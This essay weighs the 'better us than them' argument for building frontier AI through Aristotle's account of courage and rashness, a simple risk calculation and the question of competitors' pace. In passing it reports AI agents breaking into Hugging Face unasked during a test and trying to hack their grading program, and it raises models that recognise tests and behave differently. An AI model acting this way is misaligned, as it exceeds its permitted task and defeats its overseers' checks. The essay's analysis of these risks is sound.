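# Courage or Rashness? Judging the "Better Us Than Them" Case for Building Frontier AI

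## The argument that careful companies should build first

A small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several of the people who lead this work have warned that it could end in catastrophe. One reason they give for continuing is the "better us than them" argument, which holds that a careful developer should build dangerous AI because a less careful one will otherwise build it first.

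Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states the argument most fully and most closely combines warning about AI with building it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks published in January 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that humanity was about to receive almost unimaginable power and that nobody could be sure its institutions were mature enough for it. According to *Behind the Curtain* (2026), an Axios column on the essay, AI was by then doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. In June, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause in development while it prepared to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. When Amodei called in September for AI companies to slow down, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026)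 replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, which he thought worth noting even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

A person can consistently believe that frontier AI is dangerous and that it would be more dangerous if others built it. But the position is odd, because a greater danger strengthens the case for not building it and also makes it matter more who builds it if someone must.

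### What the companies are afraid of

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and "the frontier" also means the companies that make such models, which are few because of the cost. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled measuring how models improved with scale when training one cost $1,000 or $10,000, and forecasting that the trend would continue at costs up to $10 billion. By the time he spoke, the industry was approaching that sum. A company that wants to stay at the frontier therefore needs a great deal of money from investors and customers, whatever its motives.

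Amodei worries about where the trend leads. He defines "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone on a task for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. In January 2026 he thought it might be one or two years away, but could also be considerably further off.

In this debate, catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for compulsory testing of the largest models in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Unlike using a model to make a weapon, losing control of one doesn't require anyone to intend harm.

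The danger would come from misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line, and then try to find out how it behaves. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares people overseeing a system more able than themselves to a chess novice, who cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. In a serious example from July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) stressed that nobody had asked the agents to attack such targets and that they also tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, as badly aligned, could take over the entire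 internet.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, described the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic had not reached that point. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase and was better than skilled researchers at speeding up a well-defined experiment, but people still chose which problems to work on. By September, Amodei believed the process was starting across the industry. If he is right, a company that is ahead may pull further ahead, which makes being first look more valuable, but faster progress also leaves everyone less time to check what they have built.

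### The premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not we build it.
2. Who builds it changes the risk of catastrophe.
3. We would build it more safely than the developers who would otherwise lead.
4. We can make that difference only from the frontier.
5. So we should build it.

The claim that someone else will build AI if we do not can be called the replacement claim. In January 2026, Amodei gave two grounds for it: the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies stopped. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the picture of AI as a roll of cosmic dice with the same odds no matter who builds it. Whether criminals can use a model to make a weapon depends on its developer's safeguards,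 and the risk of people losing control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can inspect its inner workings, and whether the company will delay or withhold it when something looks wrong.

Steps 1 to 4 are all claims of fact. They are hard to check, but evidence could count for or against each of them. The conclusion is about what a company ought to do, so it also needs a moral premise, which the companies seldom write down. The premise is roughly that it is right to do a dangerous thing oneself when leaving it to others would be more dangerous. This is open to dispute. Most people would not accept it from an arms dealer who argued that other dealers were less scrupulous. It also does not account for the fact that the danger falls largely on people who had no say.

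A little arithmetic brings out how much weight the replacement claim carries. Call the system that settles how all this turns out the decisive system. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if a rival builds it, and *r − s* the chance if the careful company does, so that *s* is the safety advantage. Let *p* be the chance that somebody builds it even if the careful company stays out, and *q* the chance that the careful company, having joined, gets there before the others. Staying out leaves a risk of *p × r*. Joining leaves *r − q × s*, plus some amount *a* for the extra hurry that one more competitor causes (assuming that once it has joined, somebody is sure to finish). Joining is the safer course only if

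*q × s > (1 − p) × r + a*

A company can be right that it is more careful than its rivals and still add to the danger by building, either because there was a fair chance that nobody else would have gone ahead or because its arrival speeds up the others. In an example with invented figures, a rival's system carries a 20% risk, the careful company's carries 15%, and the careful company has an even chance of getting there first. If it joins, the overall risk is 17.5%, plus any risk added by hurrying. If there is a 95% chance that others would build the system anyway, staying out leaves a 19% risk, so joining helps. If that chance is only 80%, staying out leaves a 16% risk, and joining makes matters worse.

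### From an email to an essay

The argument predates today's AI systems. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through a lawsuit, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it along with Musk's reply, in which he wrote "Probably worth a conversation". Altman stated the replacement claim in one line, but he gave little reason to think the newcomers would be safer than Google. He proposed that the technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, that the staff would get start-up-like pay if it worked, and that the group would support regulation.

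That November, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails published by OpenAI. The organisation launched in December. By September 2017, its founders were disagreeing about who counted as "us" in "better us than them". That month, co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid a dictatorship built on artificial general intelligence. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create one, but they also feared that the structure under negotiation would let Musk do the same.

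Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five others founded Anthropic in 2021 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Key members of the group had worked at OpenAI, where they led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. Altman had conceived OpenAI as the alternative to Google, but people leaving the company now believed that OpenAI needed an alternative too.

In its *Core views* of March 2023, Anthropic defended building frontier models on the grounds that safety research needs them. It argued that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, so nobody could study them on weaker ones. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how safety changes with scale. If large models do prove very dangerous, convincing the world of it will take evidence from large models. The company admitted that research done for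 safety's sake might hasten the arrival of dangerous technology. It said it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only when the gap to publicly available systems had narrowed. It also acknowledged that safety might be unsolvable, in which case its job would be to sound the alarm and help stop the development of dangerous AI.

That is a good argument for working close to the frontier, but a weaker one for leading. In 2023 the company said it feared that careful researchers would be left with systems "far behind the frontier", and a developer in third place would have avoided that.

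The constitution that Anthropic publishes to guide Claude's character and conduct contains a shorter version of the argument. In it, the company calls its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Amodei's essay of November 2026 is the fullest restatement so far. He set the company a counterfactual test, that the overall risk from AI should be lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. He called stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable, but said the company would stop if it ever ceased to believe that anyone could build AI safely. He had also become convinced that the whole industry needed to slow down, though in January he had been confident that slowing was untenable.

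### Three versions of the argument

Altman in 2015 and Amodei in 2026 made slightly different claims. There are at least three accounts of how building AI lowers the risk, and people switch between them, sometimes within a paragraph.

One version of the argument is about winning the race. In a June 2015 email to Musk, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman wrote that the mission would be "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. On this view, safety comes from having the right people in control of the decisive system, so a careful company that finishes second has achieved very little, and every gain in speed counts as a gain in safety. But every competitor that thinks well of itself can reason the same way, and then all of them go faster.

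A separate idea is that a company can raise standards by example, which Amodei calls the race to the top. A company at the frontier publishes its safety techniques, and others adopt them. It shows that a responsible practice is compatible with commercial success, and rivals copy the practice to avoid losing staff or customers. It shares its analyses of risk, and outsiders become better at oversight. Amodei insists that the point is not to rush out a safe system before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. When recruits accept an offer because of a good practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. The usual example of the race to the top is the responsible scaling policy, a company's published rules tying more capable models to stronger safeguards.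 In remarks reported by Fortune (2025), Amodei noted that Anthropic was the first to issue one and that it hoped others would follow.

In the arithmetic above, a race to the top lowers *r*, the risk from everybody else's systems, so the careful company can do good without getting there first. This makes it the most attractive of the three arguments, and also the hardest to test. Rivals did publish similar frameworks, but *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) observes that this does not prove Anthropic caused them to, since all the companies faced the same pressure from regulators. In a transcript published by The Singju Post, Amodei says that others often, though not always, followed Anthropic's lead, and that Anthropic sometimes followed theirs. The hiring story is specific and easy to believe, but it comes from the person with most reason to tell it, and it shows only that rivals took an interest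 in certain practices, not that the risk fell.

Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, which has more influence over the others, but that a leading company also accelerates the field. In December 2026, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws other companies into both races (Mowshowitz, 2026). By Amodei's own account, a company's example still has some effect from second place. Mowshowitz also thinks the "top" falls woefully short of what safety requires, in which case pulling others up to it achieves little. Someone who rates Anthropic's safety work more highly will find the trade-off more favorable. The trade-off also depends on how much influence a company loses by being second, which neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz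 quantifies.

The remaining version concerns states. In his June essay Amodei argued that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind might be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. He also argued that powerful AI might make autocratic repression permanent, and that democracies should therefore form a coalition, share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. This version is mainly about what a government would do with AI that works as intended, but a democracy that won the contest could still lose control of its own systems.

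The argument that democracies must stay ahead of China supports Anthropic less than it seems to. OpenAI or Google can keep that lead, so the argument doesn't show that another American company should compete with them. It also allows democracies to slow down by as much as their lead permits. Yet Amodei relies on it in November when he explains why nobody should stop: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His disclaimer about rushing applies to competition between companies, but not between states.

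### A vanguard in the forest

In June 2026 Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, compared the reasoning with sending a vanguard into a forest of monsters. The comparison fits the research case well. If the village will have to deal with the monsters sooner or later, it makes sense for some well-prepared people to go in early, find out how they behave and report back. Toner also remarked on why the idea makes people suspicious, and there are grounds for suspicion. The monsters in the forest already exist, whereas AI companies create the systems they study. The companies also appointed themselves to this role, and investors give them more money as they build more advanced systems.

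One possible verdict on such a vanguard is that it is brave. For Aristotle, the Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, courage means facing the right dangers, for a noble end, with the right measure of fear and of confidence. Amodei's description of his own company has something of this shape. Not building would forgo the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, he wrote in September, and building too fast would be reckless, so Anthropic had looked for a "middle way". (Almost anybody can describe their own position as lying between two worse ones, so the description settles little.)

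A company that builds first may instead be rash. It may be more confident than the facts warrant that a less careful company would take its place, that it is careful itself, or that it would notice in time if it ought to turn back. Anthropic gave reason for concern about the last of these in 2023, when it warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. In that case, a company would keep getting good results from its safety tests and keep building.

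The remaining possibility is rationalization, which means giving a respectable reason for something one does from another motive, often without noticing. Karpf (2026) comes close to this verdict in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which holds that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and observes that he is very worried but not worried enough to delay the sale of shares. People inside these companies have sometimes noticed themselves doing this. In their 2017 email, Brockman and Sutskever confessed that they had let the thought of financial returns two or three years away drive their decisions. Unlike the other two verdicts, rationalization concerns why people believe the argument, and a person can believe a sound argument for a bad reason. Anthropic's presence might lower the risk even if money drew some of its people there, and its founders might be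 sincere but wrong about the odds.

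## How Aristotle separates courage from rashness

Brave people and rash people both walk towards danger, so that alone can't tell them apart. Aristotle's account of the difference starts from the doctrine of the mean, his view that a virtue lies between a vice of excess and a vice of deficiency. He meant something more demanding than the common reading, which treats the doctrine as advice to be moderate and would suit anybody defending a compromise.

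### Milo's dinner

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes the arithmetic middle, which is the same for everybody, from the middle relative to a person. The arithmetic middle between two and ten is six. But if ten pounds of food is too much for an athlete and two pounds too little, the trainer will not necessarily order six. Six pounds might be too little for Milo, a famously strong wrestler, and too much for a beginner, because the right amount depends on who is eating and what the food is for.

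Aristotle defines virtue as a trained habit of choosing the mean "relative to us", as a prudent person would determine it by reason. Prudence here means practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what to do in a particular case. The mean applies to feelings as well as acts. A person can feel too much or too little fear or confidence, and gets it right by feeling them at the right times, about the right things and in the right way.

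Scholars disagree about the words "relative to us". Winterhalter, in *The doctrine of the mean in Aristotle's ethics*, follows a reading on which they mean relative to human beings, given their nature and needs, and not to each individual. On neither reading is the amount up to us. In the example the trainer sets the portion and the wrestler eats it. An AI company that decides for itself how fast it can safely go is wrestler and trainer at once. (The outside evaluators whom Amodei proposed in September 2026 to place inside every frontier company would be a step towards having a trainer, although their job would be to check and report on the diet more than to set it.)

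Koehn (2012), in *The Archer and Aristotle's Doctrine of the Mean*, interprets the mean as whatever is enough for some objective. An archer can draw the bow too tight or too slack, and aim too high or too low, but only in relation to a target. What is enough may be a range, since no exact weight of food is the only right amount for dinner. It also need not be a moderate amount, because some objectives require a lot. If Koehn is right, nobody can judge whether a given pace of AI development is in the mean without first saying what that pace is supposed to achieve.

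### The claim to a middle way

Amodei's "middle way", between not building AI and building it too fast, resembles Aristotle's mean, but a course can lie between two extremes without being the right one. A driver going 60 miles an hour in thick fog is between parking and doing 120, but should probably be doing 15. Where the middle falls also depends heavily on which extremes are chosen. Many courses fall between Amodei's two, such as training models only for research, staying a year behind the leaders, or leading the field and releasing late. Some of Anthropic's critics would be happy with several of these.

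One of Aristotle's extremes also has very little content. As the blog post *More on the Mean* (2006) points out, "too much" fear just means more than one should have. Likewise, nobody is in favour of building too fast, and a company that says it avoids doing so has said only that it builds at the right speed, without saying what that speed is.

Not building, the other extreme, may not be a fault at all. Aristotle thinks that some acts, such as adultery and theft, have no right amount, because their names already imply that they are wrong. Critics who think it unjust to expose people to a risk of death without their agreement may put building frontier AI on the same list, and so find a middle way of building it no more acceptable than a moderate theft. Amodei answers that abstaining leaves the risk in worse hands. But he can call his position a middle one only if that answer succeeds, so calling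 it a middle one doesn't support the answer.

Moderate feelings also don't always call for moderate acts. Winterhalter argues that the doctrine is mainly about how strongly a person feels, and that the right balance may be much closer to one vice than to the other. A reader who had trained boxers made a similar point in a comment on *More on the Mean*. He could understand a soldier keeping fear and anger within bounds, but found it almost ridiculous to imagine one looking for a moderate course of action in the middle of combat. Saving one's men may require something extreme. Similarly, an AI company with the right amount of fear and confidence might build as fast as it could or shut down.

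Amodei's essay is stronger where it doesn't rely on the phrase. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. Studying their alignment then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 models could do these things, and he thought another year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. Whether or not he is right about 2023, this is how one should reason about the mean, because he ties the right pace to the circumstances and gives reasons that other people can check.

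He also says the middle way shows that a company can "build carefully and succeed commercially". But commercial success is a separate objective that appears at neither end of his scale. A pace fast enough to keep customers and investors could easily be too fast for safety, and the company would then have to choose between commercial success and safety.

### Fear, confidence and a noble end

In Aristotle's account, courage regulates two feelings, fear and confidence. The coward has too much fear and too little confidence. The fault of fearing nothing, not even earthquakes or waves, has no name, and he supposes that people who have it must be mad or insensible. The rash person has too much confidence about things that really are terrible. A modern English version of the chapter, *The motive of courage and the vices opposed to courage*, calls this person "overconfident".

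Too little fear and too much confidence are easy to confuse. Colgrove, in *Defending the Doctrine of the Mean Against Counterexamples*, describes rashness as a deficiency of fear, but also shows that a single virtue can involve more than one scale. Generosity, for example, covers both giving and taking, so a person can both give too much and take too much. Groarke (2015), in *Aristotle's Contrary Psychology*, goes further and argues that Aristotle generally saw virtue as a balance between two inclinations, each a force in its own right. If fear and confidence are separate in this way, someone can be suitably afraid of a danger and still overrate their ability to deal with it.

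This matters for AI because the companies in question talk so much about the danger. Amodei's essays are good evidence that he fears it. If he is rash, it is because he is too confident, perhaps in his company's ability to tell a safe model from an unsafe one, or in its good influence on rivals. Writing a frightening essay about risk is no evidence that such confidence is justified.

Fear should also affect the work. The classicist and philosopher Howard Curzer holds that fear makes brave people careful about how they do the brave thing, rather than inclining them to shirk it, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his *Aristotle and the Virtues*. If a developer's fear changed its public statements but not its engineering, it would not be the sort of fear that belongs to courage.

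For Aristotle, the brave person faces danger because it is noble to do so, or because it would be shameful not to. The Greek word for noble, *kalon*, can also mean beautiful, and in moral contexts it describes conduct that people rightly admire. Facing danger for other reasons is not courage, even when the danger is mortal. Aristotle says that people who die to escape poverty or an unhappy love are more cowardly than brave, because they are running away from something. By this standard, people who build AI because they could not bear to watch somebody else do it are not showing courage, however dangerous the work.

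Aristotle separates rash people from brave people partly by timing. Rash people "wish for dangers beforehand but draw back when they are in them", whereas brave people are quiet beforehand and keen when the moment comes. Rash people want to look brave, so they imitate brave people where they can. In an older translation, the rash man "blusters so long as he can do so safely". Aristotle therefore considers most rash people partly cowards.

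Applying this to AI takes some care, because drawing back may be what a good developer should do. A soldier who leaves the line has failed, but a company that halts training when a model behaves alarmingly may have done the bravest thing open to it, because halting means facing the loss of its lead, its customers and its investors. The counterpart of a soldier who boasts in camp and runs in battle would be a company that promises to put safety first, then cites changed circumstances to abandon that promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

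### Five things that look like courage

Aristotle lists five states that people mistake for courage. He was writing about individuals, but a company contains many people with different motives, so several of these states could be present in it at once.

Aristotle thinks the courage of citizens who fight to win honour and avoid disgrace is the closest to real courage. Hector, for example, stands his ground because Polydamas would reproach him if he retreated. Aristotle respects this motive, and observes that people seem bravest in states that honour the brave and disgrace cowards. AI researchers who take risks to win their colleagues' admiration, or to keep their country ahead, would have this civic courage. But it depends on what other people honour, so if their colleagues admired speed and laughed at caution, the same researchers would build boldly but be afraid to object. Builders also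 face criticism, though. Amodei notes that Anthropic's warnings and its support for regulation have led people to accuse it of hype, "doomerism" and trying to capture its regulators.

Aristotle ranks soldiers lower if they fight only because their officers force them to, by flogging those who run or by drawing up the line with a ditch behind it. A developer whose investors would ruin it for pausing is in a similar position, so it deserves little credit for continuing.

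Experience can also pass for courage. Professional soldiers know which alarms are false, and they have better weapons and more practice than other people. But when the danger grows and they are outnumbered and badly equipped, they are the first to run. The citizen troops at the temple of Hermes stayed and died after the professionals had fled. An experienced AI developer has similarly seen many predicted disasters not happen, and has good tools for testing and monitoring its models. This experience is valuable and justifies confidence about models like those the developer has already handled, but it justifies much less confidence about a model that can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

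The hopeful, whom older translations call sanguine, are confident because they have often won. Aristotle compares them to drunks. Unlike professional soldiers, who rely on skill, they rely on a record that may owe a lot to luck or weak opponents. A company could likewise grow more confident with each release that hurts nobody, even though the next model is more capable than any before it.

People who don't know they are in danger show the weakest imitation of courage. The Argives once fought a force of Spartans, thinking they were Sicyonians, and ran when they discovered the mistake. A developer that regarded frontier AI as ordinary software would also be unaware of the danger. Companies that warn about AI know that advanced AI is dangerous in general, but they might not know that the model they finished training last month is dangerous.

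People whose apparent courage comes from experience, hopefulness or ignorance have misjudged the odds, and they lose their nerve when they find out. A brave person has already looked at the odds. An observer can therefore try to tell them apart by watching what a developer does after bad news about its own systems.

Aristotle also distinguishes courage from spirit, or rage. Wounded animals charge because they are in pain, without foreseeing what will happen to them. If that were courage, he remarks, hungry asses would be brave, since they keep eating even when beaten. In AI, spirit is likely to take the form of rivalry or excitement, as when people long to beat a particular competitor or cannot leave a fascinating problem alone. Aristotle thinks spirit is the most natural of the states that resemble courage, and he says it becomes real courage once a person adds deliberate choice and the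 right motive. Competitive feeling inside a company therefore counts against it only if that feeling also determines its decisions.

Aristotle adds that sudden danger tests courage more severely than foreseen danger, because people can calculate and prepare for what they see coming but must rely on character in an emergency. A company's conduct after an unexpected discovery in the week before a launch would therefore reveal more about its character than a written safety policy, which shows how it reasons when things are calm.

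### Two rules that pull apart

Because the mean is hard to hit, Aristotle offers practical advice for getting closer to it. Two of his rules support opposite conclusions about whether to build AI.

Aristotle says that a person aiming at the mean should first keep away from the extreme that is more opposed to it. He holds that cowardice is more opposed to courage than rashness is, so this rule favours boldness. Under it, a company that thinks it could reduce the danger from AI, but is unsure whether to try, should worry more about holding back than about overreaching.

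Aristotle's other rule is that people should work against their own inclinations, which they can discover by noticing what gives them pleasure and pain. They should then drag themselves the opposite way, as one straightens a bent stick by bending it back. He says pleasure needs the most watching, because nobody judges it impartially. He recommends treating it as the elders of Troy treated Helen, when they admired her beauty but still wanted to send her home.

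The pleasures of building frontier AI include absorbing problems, money and a sense of importance. Some people also have more sympathetic motives. Amodei writes that he feels the urgency of AI's medical promise personally, because his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. That is a good reason to want the technology, but it is also a strong inclination, and somebody who has it should lean towards restraint.

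The conflict is easier to resolve given Aristotle's two reasons for thinking cowardice more contrary to courage than rashness is. One is that rashness resembles courage more closely. The other is that people regard whatever they naturally drift towards as more contrary to virtue, and most people presumably drift towards safety. That bias may be weak among the people who run AI companies, because many of those whom the danger repelled have gone and done something else. If so, they have less reason to be especially afraid of cowardice. Rashness still resembles courage more closely, but this should not reassure a developer, since it makes rashness harder to notice in oneself. For someone already drawn to building, the personal rule should normally take priority.

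Under the same rule, a critic who enjoys feeling blameless, or who finds any risk unbearable, should lean the other way, towards acting. But Curzer, quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls the chapter's guidance "simplistic, self-contradictory". Winterhalter takes the bent stick to be an image for learners, since people who already have a balanced character have nothing to straighten. A developer that claimed to be past the learning stage would have to explain why it was immune to the pressures it sees in its competitors.

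Aristotle's ranking of cowardice as worse than rashness also suits soldiers better than AI developers. A soldier's rashness mostly endangers the soldier and those nearby. When a mistake could kill people everywhere, it is far from obvious that holding back is the worse error. Defenders of building will reply that holding back could also kill people everywhere if a careless rival went ahead. That disagreement depends on facts about the rival, so no ranking of vices can settle it.

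### Does the account fit?

Aristotle might have refused to call any AI developer brave. He reserves courage in the strict sense for people who face a noble death without fear, which he says happens mostly in war. Facing death at sea or from illness does not qualify, because such a death is not noble and offers no chance to show prowess. He also mentions people who are cowards in war but spend money boldly. An executive who stakes billions of dollars on a training run looks more like them than like a soldier who risks death in battle.

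In Plato's *Laches*, Socrates asks for a broader account of courage, one that also covers people who are brave at sea, in sickness and poverty, and in politics. Aristotle chose war because it involves the greatest and noblest danger and lets people show skill, but these reasons could also apply beyond war. If the warnings about AI are correct, the danger is at least as great, and skill may affect the outcome. Even so, under Aristotle's restriction, founders who risk only their fortunes and reputations do not count as courageous.

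In the same chapter, Aristotle says that a man is not a coward for fearing outrage to his wife or children. This helps people who refuse to build frontier AI, because it implies that fear for others is not cowardice. Someone who stays out of AI because of what it might do to others may be making a mistake, but defenders of building can't call it cowardice on Aristotle's account.

The *Laches* also contains a puzzle about skill. Socrates gets the general Laches to agree that a man who dives into a well without knowing how to dive is braver than an expert who does the same. Yet the untrained diver is also more foolish, and they had already agreed that courage is noble and foolish daring is not. If Laches were right about the diver, a careless AI company would be braver than a careful one. The puzzle can be resolved because skill reduces the danger, so an expert needs less courage to make the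 same dive. A novice who dives for no good reason, when he could have learned first, is rash. If a child has fallen in and nobody else is near, the same dive may be brave, because saving the child is worth the risk.

A developer who makes the "better us than them" argument is like a fairly good diver who goes into a well because a worse diver is about to. The difference in skill is relevant, but the better diver may still not be good enough for this well. If nobody is good enough, it may be wiser to cover the well.

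A person can also show great nerve in a bad cause. In a passage quoted in *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* (2009), the British philosopher Philippa Foot compared a murderer's courage to arsenic in a place where it does not act as a poison. The arsenic is still a poison and the courage is still a virtue, but courage does not operate as a virtue when the murderer turns it to bad ends. This explains why people say that the murder took courage yet hesitate to call it a courageous act. One reader objected that a Nazi who sacrifices himself for his cause does exercise the virtue, and that there is something admirable in it. The blogger replied that Foot need not deny this. On her view, courage is a virtue because it tends to produce good action, and in the Nazi it fails to do so.

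The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) reports that Foot considered mastery of fear necessary but not sufficient for courage. Without a good end, it is daring or boldness. So judging whether AI developers are courageous requires knowing whether what they are doing is good, which depends in part on whether their building lowers the risk. Foot later allowed that acts at some distance from an evil end could be courageous, such as a soldier saving his companions in an unjust war. By this standard, an engineer who risked her job to report a fault in a model could be brave even if her company ought not to exist.

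Some philosophers would drop the doctrine of the mean. Bernard Williams thought it "better forgotten". Rosalind Hursthouse, whose arguments Koehn presents in order to answer, imagines a "fearless phobic" who is terrified of mice, the dark and enclosed spaces but does not fear death, pain or injury. This person's fault is fearing the wrong things, rather than too many or too few. She concludes that courage is a virtue because it is a right disposition towards fear, and that talk of a middle adds nothing.

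According to the blog post *More on the Mean*, Curzer replies that the phobic fears mice too much and death too little, and is in any case ill rather than wicked. Giles Pearson objected that saying someone fears mice "too much" implies that some fear of mice would be appropriate. The post responds that we judge a person's fears as a pattern, in which fear should rise with the danger, so anyone frightened of a mouse should be more frightened of an armed enemy. Koehn adds that mice do bite and spread disease, and that one can be too relaxed about them. In *An Ingenuous Account of the Doctrine of the Mean*, Martin accepts that a virtue may have many opposing vices and claims only that it always has at least two, one of excess and one of deficiency.

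Much of this dispute is about wording, since everyone agrees that the phobic has gone wrong and roughly how. But Hursthouse is right that we need to ask what someone fears, not only how much. A company that dreaded finishing second but was relaxed about losing control of its own models would be a corporate version of her phobic, full of fear but of the wrong things. Curzer's description would fit it equally well, since it would fear defeat too much and its models too little. Pearson's objection has no force here, because some fear of defeat is reasonable for a company that really is safer than its rivals.

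### Six questions to ask of a developer

Aristotle gives no formula for finding the mean. He says that how far a person can stray from it before deserving blame depends on the particular facts, and that "the decision rests with perception". But his account does indicate which facts to look at. For a company that builds dangerous AI on the grounds that others would do it worse, there are six questions to ask about those facts, one of which goes beyond anything he wrote.

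1. Does the developer see the danger at its true size? It can go wrong by exaggerating as well as by playing down, and exaggerating the danger from rivals is a convenient mistake for a company that wants to build. Ignorance is not always an excuse. Foot thought that a person who never troubles to learn basic first aid is short of charity, however kind their intentions, and a developer that could have tested for a danger and did not is open to a similar complaint.

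2. Has it earned its confidence? The confidence in question covers more than its skill with models. It extends to the replacement claim and to the size of its safety advantage. Past success counts only so far as the next system resembles the earlier ones.

3. Whose lives are at risk? Aristotle's brave soldier stakes his own. AI developers stake their own and everybody else's, and Aristotle has little to say about that in his chapters on courage. This question needs help from ideas about justice and consent.

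4. Is the stated end the real one? Most people have mixed motives, and a developer may want safety, money and glory all at once. The thing to find out is which of them prevails when they recommend different actions.

5. Does its conduct hold when that costs something? Precautions that also please customers reveal little about character. It is more telling when a developer gives up revenue, time or its lead for the sake of the purpose it has announced.

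6. Is there a point at which it would stop? A developer should be able to describe that point before reaching it, in terms that an outsider could check. Otherwise it can always decide on arrival that the point lies a little further on.

The answers bear on different verdicts, so they can't be added into a single score. Pure motives don't keep a developer from being rash if it misjudges the danger or is overconfident. A developer whose real aim is profit is self-serving, even if its forecasts turn out to be right.

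A developer can hold firm when that requires sacrifices and still be ready to stop, provided it is committed to making AI less dangerous rather than to building it. Aristotle's brave person acts "according to the merits of the case", and the merits can change, so keeping that commitment will sometimes mean giving up building. A company that would go on building whatever it learned is more like Aristotle's hungry asses, which keep eating even when they are beaten.

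## Would others build it anyway, and does another careful builder lower the risk?

A company that makes the "better us than them" argument has to be confident about what its rivals would do without it and how much safer it makes the world by joining them. It cannot observe either directly. On Aristotle's account, such confidence is rash if it goes beyond what the facts warrant, and by late 2026 many relevant facts were available.

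### Eventually, or just as soon?

The replacement claim is easiest to defend as "somebody will build it eventually". In early 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside frontier companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants. If Anthropic had closed that spring, the other three, all large American developers, would have carried on.

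Companies further back can catch up quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that OpenAI said little about its methods, but that the release showed the approach worked, so competitors knew where to put their effort. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek, having mastered the same approach, released R1. R1 was also an open-weight model, so anybody could download its trained parameters and run or alter it, and no company can withdraw such a model after releasing it.

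By late 2026 the leading companies may have been only weeks apart. In November, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) judged in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic was on course for a lead of less than a month. This is one outsider's forecast, and companies keep some of their best models private. If it is roughly right, a rival would reach any given level of capability within about a month of Anthropic.

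But rivals might not be as close as they are today if Anthropic had never existed. The law professors Arbel and Tokson describe AI knowledge as leaky. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Companies also use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. If the accusation is correct, some of the rivals Anthropic gives as its reason for building have learned from its models. They could have copied OpenAI's models instead, so Anthropic's effect on their progress may be small, but it probably isn't zero.

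Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where rivals lack the factories and craft knowledge to catch up. They think much of the American lead in AI also rested on chips, data and money until o1 shifted the competition towards algorithms, where Chinese companies could compete more easily. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China. That policy makes sense only if outsiders can slow a rival down, so he must accept that what others do can affect how soon China builds powerful AI.

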